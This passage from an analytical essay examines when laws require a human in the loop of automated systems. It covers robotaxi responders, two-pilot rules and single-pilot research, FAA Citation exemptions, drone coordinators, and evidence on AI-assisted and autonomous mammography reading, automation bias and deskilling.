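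The demand is now for a human who can respond at the roadside or by telephone, rather than one in the driver's seat. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) records that Governor Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026. The service workers' union SEIU sponsored an earlier version, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1246* (2026). Senator Dave Cortese, who wrote the bill, wants to ensure that when a driverless vehicle crashes or blocks an emergency lane, "a human being is there to respond, immediately", according to his office's *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. The bill's provisions take effect in July 2028, according to a legislative summary on CalMatters (2026). The legislature could use the time before then to attach penalties to the notices. The DMV already collects each company's mileage, so it could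 set fines that rise with the number of violations per million miles. A company would then pay more if its software kept making the same mistake.

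## The rule of two pilots

An autopilot flies an airliner for most of a long journey and can land it at suitably equipped airports. Airlines must still put two qualified pilots in the cockpit, and regulators make them check those pilots far more thoroughly than Uber checked its safety operators. The European Union's two-pilot rule covers commercial flights in any jet and in any other aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats, according to *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), a study for the EU's aviation regulator, EASA. US airline rules also require at least two pilots.

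Many smaller aircraft may legally fly with one pilot. A companion study, *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), says regulators treat large aeroplanes differently mainly because a crash could kill ten to a hundred times as many people.

### How airlines check a pilot

| Check | What it establishes | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
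| Licence and simulator checks | The pilot could fly and handle emergencies on the day of the test | Usually every six to twelve months |
| Medical certificate | The doctor found no condition likely to cause a sudden collapse | For a US airline captain, every year, or every six months from age 40 |
| Alcohol and drug tests | The pilot was sober at that moment | At random, after accidents and on suspicion |
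| Duty-time limits | The pilot had time to sleep | With every roster |
| The other pilot | The pilot is acting and answering normally | Throughout the flight, apart from breaks |

US pilots may not fly within eight hours of drinking, or with a blood alcohol level of 0.04 per cent or more, which is half California's limit for drivers. In recent years airlines have had to give random alcohol tests to 10 per cent of their safety-critical staff each year, so an average pilot takes about one a decade. The tests work mainly by deterrence, and the penalties are heavy. In *Disqualification for Airman and Medical Certificate Holders Based on Alcohol Violations* (2004), the FAA, the US aviation regulator, proposed that a pilot who reached 0.04 per cent or refused a test should also fail the medical standard.

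Duty-time limits have a different weakness, which is that they don't ensure pilots sleep during their time off. A pilot with a sick child at home may have ten hours off and sleep for three of them. When the FAA wrote its current limits, it first proposed that airlines also evaluate their crews for fatigue, but it dropped this idea along with others it judged too costly or impractical. It also exempted all-cargo flights from the limits, although cargo pilots often fly at night.

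Rutten and colleagues also say that doctors cannot predict more than half of incapacitation events at a periodic medical examination. These examinations depend partly on what pilots tell doctors. In March 2015, after the captain left to use the toilet, a Germanwings co-pilot locked him out of the cockpit and flew an Airbus into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The co-pilot had a valid medical certificate, but had hidden from the airline that doctors had recently judged him unfit for work. The captain might have stopped him had he been in the cockpit.

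All these checks take place before the flight or at isolated moments. Only the other pilot can notice that someone who was healthy, rested and sober at take-off is no longer making sense four hours later.

The medical standard itself relies on that colleague. Many regulators accept a pilot whose risk of sudden incapacitation is no more than about 1 per cent a year. The usual reasoning behind this "1% rule" spreads the risk over the 8,760 hours in a year. It then assumes that a tenth of flying time is so close to the ground that a slow handover would be fatal, and that the second pilot fails to save the aircraft in one such case in a hundred:

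(0.01 ÷ 8,760) × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 1 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour,

or about one crash in a billion hours. If a pilot flew alone, the last factor would rise towards 1. The risk would be about a hundred times higher for the same medical certificate, unless automation could land the aircraft.

### What a colleague notices

American records from 1980 to 1989 offer a rough test of that assumption. Scheduled airlines had 51 recorded cases of pilot incapacitation, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, and Rutten and colleagues report that every death was on a single-pilot flight.

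The records may leave out lone pilots who blacked out briefly, landed and told nobody, which would make flying alone look more dangerous than it was. Charter aircraft of that period also had much less automation than modern airliners. And 51 successes cannot confirm the one-in-a-hundred figure, because a true failure rate of 6 per cent could still produce a run like that by luck. Still, the evidence that a second pilot usually takes over safely when a colleague collapses is better than the evidence for most presence requirements.

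Gradual or partial incapacitation is harder to notice. In a 1971 simulator study, colleagues took 1.5 minutes on average to detect simulated subtle incapacitation, with a range from 30 seconds to four minutes. That delay hardly matters in cruise, but an airliner on final approach descends at about 700 feet a minute, so it would lose roughly 1,000 feet in the average time.

The EASA project also surveyed European pilots online. About 6,300 replied, and 4,161 of them gave information about incapacitation or impairment. On average they had noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, or once or twice a year for a pilot who flies 700 hours a year. Medical incapacitation occurs less than once per million flight hours. The survey did not define "subtle", the answers probably include severe tiredness, and pilots who had seen an incident had more reason to reply.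 Even if the true rate is a tenth of the reported one, subtle incapacitation is still much more common than medical incapacitation.

Pilots mentioned fatigue more than any other type of impairment. Many had fallen asleep in the cockpit or seen a colleague do so. A single-pilot flight would therefore sometimes replace a flight with two tired pilots.

European rules already let one pilot sleep in their seat for up to 45 minutes in quiet periods, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly, a practice called controlled rest. On a flight by the Indonesian airline Batik Air in January 2024, the captain slept under a similar arrangement, and the co-pilot, who had newborn twins at home, dozed off while alone on watch. The Airbus flew for about 28 minutes with both pilots asleep. Then the captain woke up, found that they were off course and landed safely.

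### One pilot awake for two and a half hours

Aircraft manufacturers want to make these solo periods longer. In "extended minimum-crew operations", or eMCO, one pilot would fly alone in cruise while the other slept outside the cockpit, and both would be at the controls for take-off and landing. US rules limit a crew of two to eight or nine hours of flying, depending on when they start, so longer flights carry a third pilot and sometimes a fourth. With eMCO, two pilots might cover some of those flights. The manufacturers argue that automation already handles most tasks in cruise, and that better warning systems, new procedures and sensors that monitor the pilot can make up for the absent second pilot.

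EASA hired the Dutch and German aerospace research centres to find out whether this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. They studied solo periods of 150 minutes, measured from when the resting pilot left the cockpit until they returned. Before the break, the two pilots would review the state of the aircraft, the route ahead and what to do if something failed. The autopilot would stay on. If the work became too much for one person, the pilot flying would call the other back. The returning pilot would wait for sleep inertia, the grogginess after sleep, to wear off, and then get a briefing before taking over any duties.

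The researchers ran two simulator experiments. The first used an Airbus A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and waking up. Eighty per cent of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The crews were bored throughout, and their workload was comfortable or lower. Mackworth's radar watchers missed submarines under the same conditions. But two-pilot crews get tired as well, and the project's literature review found no good evidence on how a long spell alone in the cockpit affects people. The experiment therefore shows that a lone pilot is often tired, but not how much of the tiredness comes from being alone.

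In the second experiment, crews solved problems in an Airbus A350 simulator. During a medical emergency in the cabin, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to. Nobody noticed until the resting pilot came back and the two worked through the decision together. One mistake doesn't show how often this happens, and pilots in pairs choose badly too. But it does show how a second pilot's check can catch a mistake that the lone pilot has no reason to doubt because the choice seems right.

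Pilots who called their colleague back early in the emergency had a lower workload than those who waited. But the pilot who has to decide whether to call for help may be too busy or too tired to see that they need it.

Waking the other pilot does not solve the problem at once. Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes, in which time an airliner cruising at 900 km/h covers about 525 kilometres. The procedure in the experiment kept the woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed period, and most participants had trouble obeying it, especially when the captain was the one who had been asleep. Some called it unrealistic, with reason, since few captains would stay out of decisions while a co-pilot dealt with an emergency. But Rutten and colleagues warn that people judge their own grogginess badly and may overestimate their abilities.

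A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves no time for any of this. At 35,000 feet a person has about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and the resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask within that time. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because the lone pilot must stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours, and healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average.

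The A320 experiment also produced some evidence for the idea. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted solo period as they did in normal operation, and the researchers saw no effect of sleep inertia on performance. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because the resting pilot was already back in the cockpit when the fire started, though they had been up for less than three minutes. The experiment also had few participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Crews said they found it hard to work as a team again after the interruption.

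### Replacing the colleague's eyes

If the lone pilot becomes incapacitated, the aircraft must detect this, wake the other pilot and keep flying safely in the meantime. The project found no single instrument that can detect every form of incapacitation. A colleague can notice closed eyes, sweating, a change of skin colour or a strange instruction, and then ask a question to find out more, while each available sensor detects only some of these signs.

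- Cameras can detect drooping eyelids, with much the same weaknesses as in cars.
- Software can look for illogical inputs, but a pilot in cruise may go a long time without making any.
- Electrodes that record the heart or brain would reveal more, but pilots are unlikely to accept wearing them, and European data protection law restricts the use of such data.
- A device that the pilot must answer at intervals, like the dead man's switch on a train, can detect a collapse. It has to avoid false alarms and must not distract the pilot from other work.

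One manufacturer suggested that a flight attendant could also check on the pilot. If the attendant visited every 15 minutes and the pilot collapsed at a random moment, the attendant would take 7.5 minutes on average to discover it, five times as long as the colleague took in the 1971 study. An attendant would notice an unconscious pilot but might well miss a confused one. Cargo flights often have no attendants.

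A delay of 7.5 minutes may nonetheless be acceptable in cruise. Little happens to an airliner on autopilot in most such intervals, though the design depends on the autopilot remaining safe until someone takes over. Bainbridge's requirement of an automatic response to fast failures is easier to meet at 35,000 feet than on a motorway. The delay is harder to accept when a pilot becomes impaired and then has to deal with a second problem, such as a storm or a failed system, before anyone has noticed the impairment.

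### Unproven is different from unsafe

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". The study did not measure accident rates, so it did not find that eMCO is dangerous, though opponents can easily read it that way. No simulator study could measure those rates, because fatal airline accidents occur about once in several million flights. The researchers therefore had to break the job into parts and ask whether anything could do each part as well as a second pilot.

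Their answers differ in strength. They found that existing equipment detects incapacitation more slowly and less accurately than a colleague does, and they found no substitute for a colleague in checking decisions. The evidence on sleep inertia conflicts. They could conclude nothing about the manufacturers' new systems, because the manufacturers said the systems would exist but withheld the details. The new systems might match a second pilot, but a regulator cannot approve equipment based on a promise, and it is reasonable that the companies that want the change should bear the burden of proof.

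The manufacturers' commercial case is also uncertain. Assuming Europe's limits on working hours stayed the same, the study projected that eMCO would add equipment and training costs and bring no savings. Airlines would probably need those limits to change before they could fly long routes with fewer pilots. Extra sleep on board could be a benefit in itself, but the study could not establish whether pilots would be better rested.

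Pilots' unions oppose the idea. The European Cockpit Association, which represents them in Brussels, has campaigned under the slogan "One Means None", meaning that if the only pilot fails, nobody is left to take over. Its members' jobs are at stake, as the truck drivers' were in California, but the safety argument has much better support here. Rouwhorst and Ferraiuolo (2025) report in *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* that the subject was so sensitive that EASA asked the project to stop updating its website and kept it away from public events. The project still consulted the unions and three manufacturers, Airbus, Dassault and Embraer, in closed workshops. More openness might have put some pressure on the manufacturers to show their evidence.

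EASA has turned to a "smart cockpit", with systems that reduce workload and monitor whether pilots are alert, according to Gilbert in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*. The technology will first have to prove useful in aircraft that still have two pilots. This order is sensible because the second pilot provides a benchmark. An airline could record when the sensor and the second pilot each detected that the other pilot was drowsy. It would learn much less about collapses because they are rare. An airline with 100 aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year would expect fewer than one a year, in 400,000 hours of flying.

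### A logbook entry in place of a second pilot

In late September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ended exemptions that had let trained pilots fly some Cessna Citation business jets alone. The change took effect immediately. The FAA had granted these exemptions since 1984 for Citation models certified for two pilots under Part 25, its standard for large transport aircraft. Other Citation models are certified under Part 23, the standard for smaller aircraft, which allows a single pilot if the aircraft has the right equipment.

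Most of these exemptions belonged to training providers. A provider trained a pilot, an examiner checked the pilot, and a logbook entry then allowed the pilot to fly without a second pilot. In 2024 the FAA learned that some organisations were offering the training under someone else's exemption, and it began a wider review. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) describes incomplete records, flight training given in a ground-based device in breach of the exemptions' conditions, and improper checks by examiners, some of whom falsified records.

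Of the 14 exemption holders in the category that the FAA reviewed, mostly smaller training businesses, 13 lost their exemption or could not renew it. Some had broken the conditions and others had not answered the FAA's requests for information, so the figure is not a count of frauds. It is still a high failure rate for a system whose main safeguard was paperwork.

The notice cites two fatal crashes as further grounds. In May 2025 a Citation with a single pilot crashed near San Diego, killing all six people on board and injuring eight on the ground. Six months earlier, an examiner working for an exemption holder had given the pilot an improper check. The pilot's logbook would presumably have shown a check on the right date. Investigators have not yet determined the cause of the crash, so it is unclear whether a proper check would have prevented it.

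The second crash, in Statesville, North Carolina, killed seven people that December. Ryan (2026), in *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*, reports that the pilot's son was on board and had a private pilot's licence, but was not qualified to act as second-in-command. The flight therefore did not meet the rule, even with two licensed pilots on board. The cause of this crash has not been determined either. By the FAA's account, the flight lacked a legally required crew member, so it is better evidence of poor compliance with the two-pilot rule than of a flaw in the exemptions.

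Pilots could also keep using certificates after the exemptions behind them had ended. When an airline loses an exemption, it stops its pilots from using it, but the Citation training providers had no further contact with the people they had trained. The FAA thought a pilot would probably not know when a provider's exemption had ended. That pilot could go on flying alone without realizing it was illegal.

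### Twice the rate of what?

According to the notice, Part 25 Citations with one pilot had about twice the accident rate of Part 23 Citations with one pilot over 18 years. People can easily mistake this for a comparison between one pilot and two. AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026) reports that Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told an industry conference in October that the exempted flights had more than twice the accident record of two-pilot operations. He may have had other data in mind, but the notice contains no such comparison.

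| Aircraft | Crew | Accident rate in the FAA's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Part 25 Citations | One pilot, under an exemption | About 2 |
| Part 23 Citations | One pilot, as certified | 1 |
| Part 25 Citations | Two pilots | Not included |

The doubled rate suggests that flying alone went worse in aircraft that the manufacturer had designed for two pilots. It does not measure what a second pilot adds, because both groups in the comparison had a single pilot.

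Even that conclusion is shaky, because the FAA divided accidents by the number of aircraft and not by the hours they flew. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 exempted jets each fly 300 hours a year and have two accidents in ten years, while 100 others each fly 150 hours a year and have one. The first group has twice the rate per aircraft. Per hour, the two are identical:

2 ÷ (100 × 300 × 10) = 1 ÷ (100 × 150 × 10) = 1 accident per 150,000 hours.

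The error could also go the other way. If the older jets fly less, their rate per hour is more than twice as high. The FAA also had to make assumptions about how many pilots were on board, though it calls them conservative.

Other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap. The Part 23 group includes newer models with modern cockpits, such as the Citation Mustang. The exempted aircraft are heavier and mostly older, and an owner who buys an old jet because it is cheap may also spend less on maintenance and practice. Poor training may be the most important factor, given the review's findings. If so, proper training with honest checks might close much of the gap without a second pilot. A useful study would compare the same models flown by one pilot and by two, per flight hour, and adjust for the pilots' experience.

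The FAA did not need such a study to stop granting exemptions. An exemption is lawful only if it does not reduce safety or if it provides an equivalent level of safety, and falsified checks are enough to destroy confidence that it meets either condition. The objection to how the agency acted is stronger. The National Business Aviation Association, which represents companies that use business aircraft, complained that the decision punished pilots who had followed the rules and that the FAA had not notified operators directly. Citation Jet Pilots, an owners' group, requested the accident data under freedom of information law. The two groups also asked for a 90-day delay and a joint working group (Ryan, 2026, *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions*).

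Bedford has since said that he is willing to keep talking. *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* (Ryan, 2026) reports that extra training and changes to the aircraft might persuade the FAA to consider a new route. If the agency does, it should keep its own register of approved pilots and have its own inspectors check a random sample of them in flight. Either measure would have exposed much of what went wrong without relying on logbooks.

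### Drones without certified pilots

Drone law is moving from individual certificates to company responsibility. Under Part 107, the US rule for most small commercial drones since 2016, a certified remote pilot must keep the drone in sight and may fly only one at a time, unless the FAA grants a waiver. These limits suit someone photographing a building site but make little sense for a delivery company whose drones follow programmed routes over a whole town.

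In August 2025 the FAA proposed a rule, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight at or below 400 feet. Some could weigh as much as 1,320 pounds (600 kg) with their load. For the larger or riskier operations, the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two required positions. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, and flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. The proposal sets no general limit on how many drones one person can oversee. Instead, the FAA would judge each plan to fly several at once. The same staffing question arises for robotaxis and their remote assistants.

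The Transportation Security Administration would itself assess whether coordinators are security threats. It would check them against watchlists, and might check their immigration status and take their fingerprints for a criminal record search. Employers would be responsible for ensuring that coordinators are trained, rested and sober, under what DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) calls a "corporate responsibility model".

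The Citation case supports this model in one respect. The FAA objected there that the exemption holders had no continuing role in the flights, whereas a drone company employs its coordinators, sets their hours and would lose its authorisation if it broke the rules. A pilot's certificate would also be weak evidence that someone could do the job, as a driving licence is for remote assistants. But an employer can neglect its own rules, as Uber did with its drug tests. Part 108 would require companies to keep training records, but the Citation review showed that such records are of little use if nobody compares them with what people can do. The FAA could give coordinators a short simulator test during unannounced visits, with a lost signal or a helicopter in the drone's path.

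The proposal would also require pilots of ordinary aircraft to give way to drones in some areas if their aircraft does not broadcast its position electronically, even though a drone is hard to see from a moving cockpit. Drones would detect and avoid aircraft that do broadcast. The FAA reopened public comment on this part of the proposal in January 2026.

Part 108 is not yet in force. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing the final text since 10 July, and that the statutory deadline for the rule was 7 December. Until the FAA publishes the rule, companies that want to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight need individual waivers and exemptions. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the drone industry association AUVSI, says this "patchwork" has kept such flights from growing.

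## Qualified doctors reading scans with AI

US law on mammograms (breast X-rays) requires doctors to be individually qualified and to have done a minimum amount of recent work, whereas the FAA's drone proposal would replace the pilot's certificate with duties on the company. According to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which writes the detailed rules, Congress passed the mammogram law in 1992 after Senate hearings found poor equipment, badly trained doctors and little inspection.

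The current text, in eCFR's *Quality standards*, lets a physician read mammograms independently only with:

- a state medical licence;
- certification in a suitable specialty, or three months of formal training in reading mammograms;
- 60 hours of education in mammography;
- experience of reading 240 examinations under supervision within six months.

After that, the physician must read at least 960 examinations every two years and earn 15 education credits every three years. A physician who reads too few must read up to 240 more under supervision before working alone again. Each report must name the physician who interpreted the images, so a clinic cannot lawfully let software issue a report by itself.

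The minimum of 960 examinations in two years comes to about two per working day. Screening finds roughly five cancers per thousand women, so a doctor who only just meets the minimum will find about five in that time. The English screening programme expects each reader to interpret 5,000 examinations a year, about ten times the US rate. A reader can meet either minimum and still be short of sleep. The US rule requires a clinic that still uses film to test its film processor every day before developing any patient's images, but it doesn't require anyone to test the doctor at the start of a shift.

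British radiation law requires a human reader. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, or IR(ME)R, give legal duties to employers, referrers, practitioners and operators. In *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)*, the NHS tells developers in England that only a suitably trained human can be responsible for the clinical evaluation of an exposure, and that AI may support human decisions but not replace them. This person does not have to be a doctor, and many mammogram readers in England are radiographers with extra training.

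This bar applies only to images made with ionising radiation, regardless of how hard they are to read. IR(ME)R covers X-rays and CT scans but not MRI, ultrasound or photographs of the eye. An English hospital may not let software report a normal chest X-ray by itself, but the regulations do not apply to software that reports a brain MRI. The distinction has some logic, because a patient whose X-ray or CT scan nobody evaluates has been exposed to radiation without benefit. That justifies requiring an evaluation, but not necessarily one by a human.

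### One reader where there were two

Most European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need a second radiologist. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*).

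| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading work fell by 44 per cent. About nine examinations in ten went to a single reader, which gives

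0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 readings per examination

instead of two, so the saving comes almost entirely from dropping the second reader.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a normal result. They matter because a method that finds more cancers at screening might be finding mostly harmless ones. The researchers set a limit in advance of 20 per cent more interval cancers with AI. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the result fell narrowly within the limit. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced 12 per cent fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93, but a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. There is much stronger evidence that AI increased the number of cancers found at screening. *Augmentation or erosion?*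 (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI is good evidence for using one radiologist instead of two to read most mammograms. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial did not test screening without a radiologist.

Norwegian screening records suggest how much that last reader adds. *Performance across different versions* found that the software version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had detected. If a programme had sent home every woman with a lower score without a human reading her scan, it would have missed about one in eight of those cancers, or about one in fifteen with a newer version. A programme could miss fewer by discharging only the women with the very lowest scores. The software might also offset some of the missed cancers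 by catching others, since it gave its top score to 45 per cent of the interval cancers, which the screening readers had not caught. But many healthy women get that score too, so somebody would still have to work out which women had cancer.

### AI alone, doctor alone and both

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, comes closer to testing AI without a radiologist. Two radiologists and an AI system each judged the same mammograms. One radiologist plus AI found 4 per cent more cancers than the two radiologists, and AI alone found 2 per cent fewer, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a September 2026 review. The difference between AI alone and the two radiologists could easily have been due to chance.

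"AI alone" still involved doctors. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists worked without seeing the AI's results, and that any mammogram above a set AI score went to a consensus conference, where doctors decided whom to call back. The study therefore supports AI as a first filter, but it doesn't show how well AI would do if it also made the final decision about suspicious scans.

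AI-STREAM, a Korean study, compared a single reader with and without AI. With AI, the reader found 5.70 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.01 without it, and did not call back significantly more women. The review advises against averaging these studies with MASAI because they were designed to answer different questions.

Doctors may be less accurate than AI at diagnosing from a written case. Sánchez found only one randomised trial, in which 50 doctors worked through six cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74, while GPT-4 alone scored 92. The model is now several generations old, and the doctors read case summaries without meeting a patient. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can check a mark on an image by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested that explanation, but it matters because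 companies are moving from software that marks images to software that drafts whole reports. In 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status, which speeds up a review but does not permit sales, to report-drafting software from Aidoc in June (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026) and from Harrison.ai in November (company announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

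### When the AI is wrong

A radiologist who adds something on average may still add little when the AI is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

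| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last group had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). They showed automation bias even though they would meet any qualification rule.

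The effect is probably smaller in a clinic. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a real product's, and no patient depended on the ratings. The radiologists also never worked without suggestions, so the table compares good advice with bad advice, and part of the gap comes from the good advice helping them.

These results are compatible with MASAI's. Suppose a very experienced radiologist would rate 78 per cent of mammograms correctly without AI, which is an invented figure. If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the assisted radiologist gets

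82.3(1 − *e*) + 45.5*e* = 82.3 − 36.8*e*

per cent right. That beats 78 as long as the AI is wrong in fewer than about 12 per cent of cases. An accurate system can thus improve the average while making its own mistakes harder for the doctor to catch. A law that requires a doctor in order to catch those mistakes depends on the right-hand column.

An AI system can mislead readers as much by failing to mark a cancer as by making a wrong mark. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, ten NHS readers looked at cancers that an AI system had failed to flag. Their median detection rate was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. The difference is large, although the experiment had only ten readers and its test set contained many more AI errors than a normal day's work.

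Experience seems to protect some readers fully from being misled by false AI marks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, such marks cut the share of brain scans that inexperienced readers called normal from 63 to 23 per cent, while very experienced readers stayed at 63 per cent. Each group made only 30 readings per condition, so the contrast with Dratsch's experienced readers may be partly due to chance.

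There is little evidence that training protects doctors from wrong AI advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and wrong advice from a language model still made their reasoning worse. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. In another experiment, wrong advice did about as much harm when doctors believed it came from a human expert. This is a reason for readers to record their own opinion before seeing advice from a person or AI, as in ScreenTrustCAD. Doing so takes longer, and readers don't have the AI's marks to help them during the first look.

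### Skills that fade

A doctor who always works with AI may also get worse at working without it. In 2025 a team led by Krzysztof Budzyń reported on four Polish centres that had introduced software to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer (summarised in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without the software in the three months after.

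The software may not be the cause. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025) noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been busier. Zhou adds that the patients differed, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

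*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no such loss. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the period and 27.2 per cent after it. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had the software, but kept no clear gain after it was removed.

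The two results do not necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss may be temporary. The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a moderate loss, because its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one.

The uncertainty matters for mammography because the US minimum of 960 readings counts both assisted and unassisted readings, so a doctor could meet it for years without reading a mammogram unaided. If regulators want doctors to be able to take over when the software fails, they could require some of the 960 readings to be unaided, much as Bainbridge wanted plant operators to have some hands-on time in each shift. Patients whose mammograms are read unaided might lose some of the benefit of AI, so the clinic should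 add the AI's opinion afterwards.

### Reports that no clinician reads

Regulators have allowed a few systems to report without a human reader, each within narrow limits.

| System | What it reports alone | What goes to a human |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), US, 2018 | Whether a person with diabetes has more than mild eye damage | Everyone with a positive result |
| ChestLink, EU, 2022 | Chest X-rays with no abnormality | Every other chest X-ray |
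| Vara, EU, 2026 | Clearly normal screening mammograms | Every other mammogram |

IDx-DR screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result. In the trial of 900 people that led to its authorisation, it detected 87.2 per cent of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those without it.

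Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 200 have the disease. The software will refer about 174 of the 200 and miss the other 26, who will be told to come back in a year. It will also refer about 74 healthy people. The disease usually progresses slowly, and the next test may catch the missed cases. Many people with diabetes skip their eye examinations, so for them the alternative to the software is no test. That argument is much weaker in mammography, where the alternative is a reading by two radiologists.

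ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, issues a report only if it finds nothing wrong. Vara, a Berlin company, applies the same idea to breast screening. Constantin (2026) reports in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that Vara received a European certificate, or CE mark, in September 2026. Vara estimates that about 97 per cent of screening mammograms are normal, according to Pixel Magazine's *IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista* (2026). Even a cautious system could therefore remove a lot of work.

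The certificate lets Vara sell the product for this purpose, but each screening programme's rules still apply. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that Germany's programme requires two independent radiologists. That study, PRAIM, tested Vara's software on German mammograms that radiologists still read. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives its main result as 6.7 cancers found per thousand women with AI and 5.7 without. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one. Like MASAI, PRAIM does not show what happens when no human reads the scans.

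These systems use safeguards in place of a human reader. One is to limit the software to one kind of patient and one question. But a specialist who looks at a retina may notice glaucoma, while software built to find diabetic damage will not. Another safeguard is a referral rule that sends every doubtful case to a person. As with robotaxis that call for remote help, this rule misses cases where the system is confident but wrong.

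The third is liability. The maker of IDx-DR has said it accepts responsibility for the device's diagnoses when clinics use it as directed, and carries malpractice insurance. New EU product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, cover software, so a patient injured by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. Liability is less clear when a doctor works with AI. Sánchez notes that the doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. The body that handles claims against the NHS in England has reportedly received its first cases in which AI may have played a part.

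None of the three protects against software that performs badly in a new setting. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. It turned out to miss two-thirds of cases. Doctors were present throughout, but each saw only one patient's alerts at a time, so they could not have worked out the miss rate. A regulator that removes the human reader should therefore require regular checks of the software's results across all patients. The sepsis case suggests requiring these checks even when the reader stays.

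### How to test a reader

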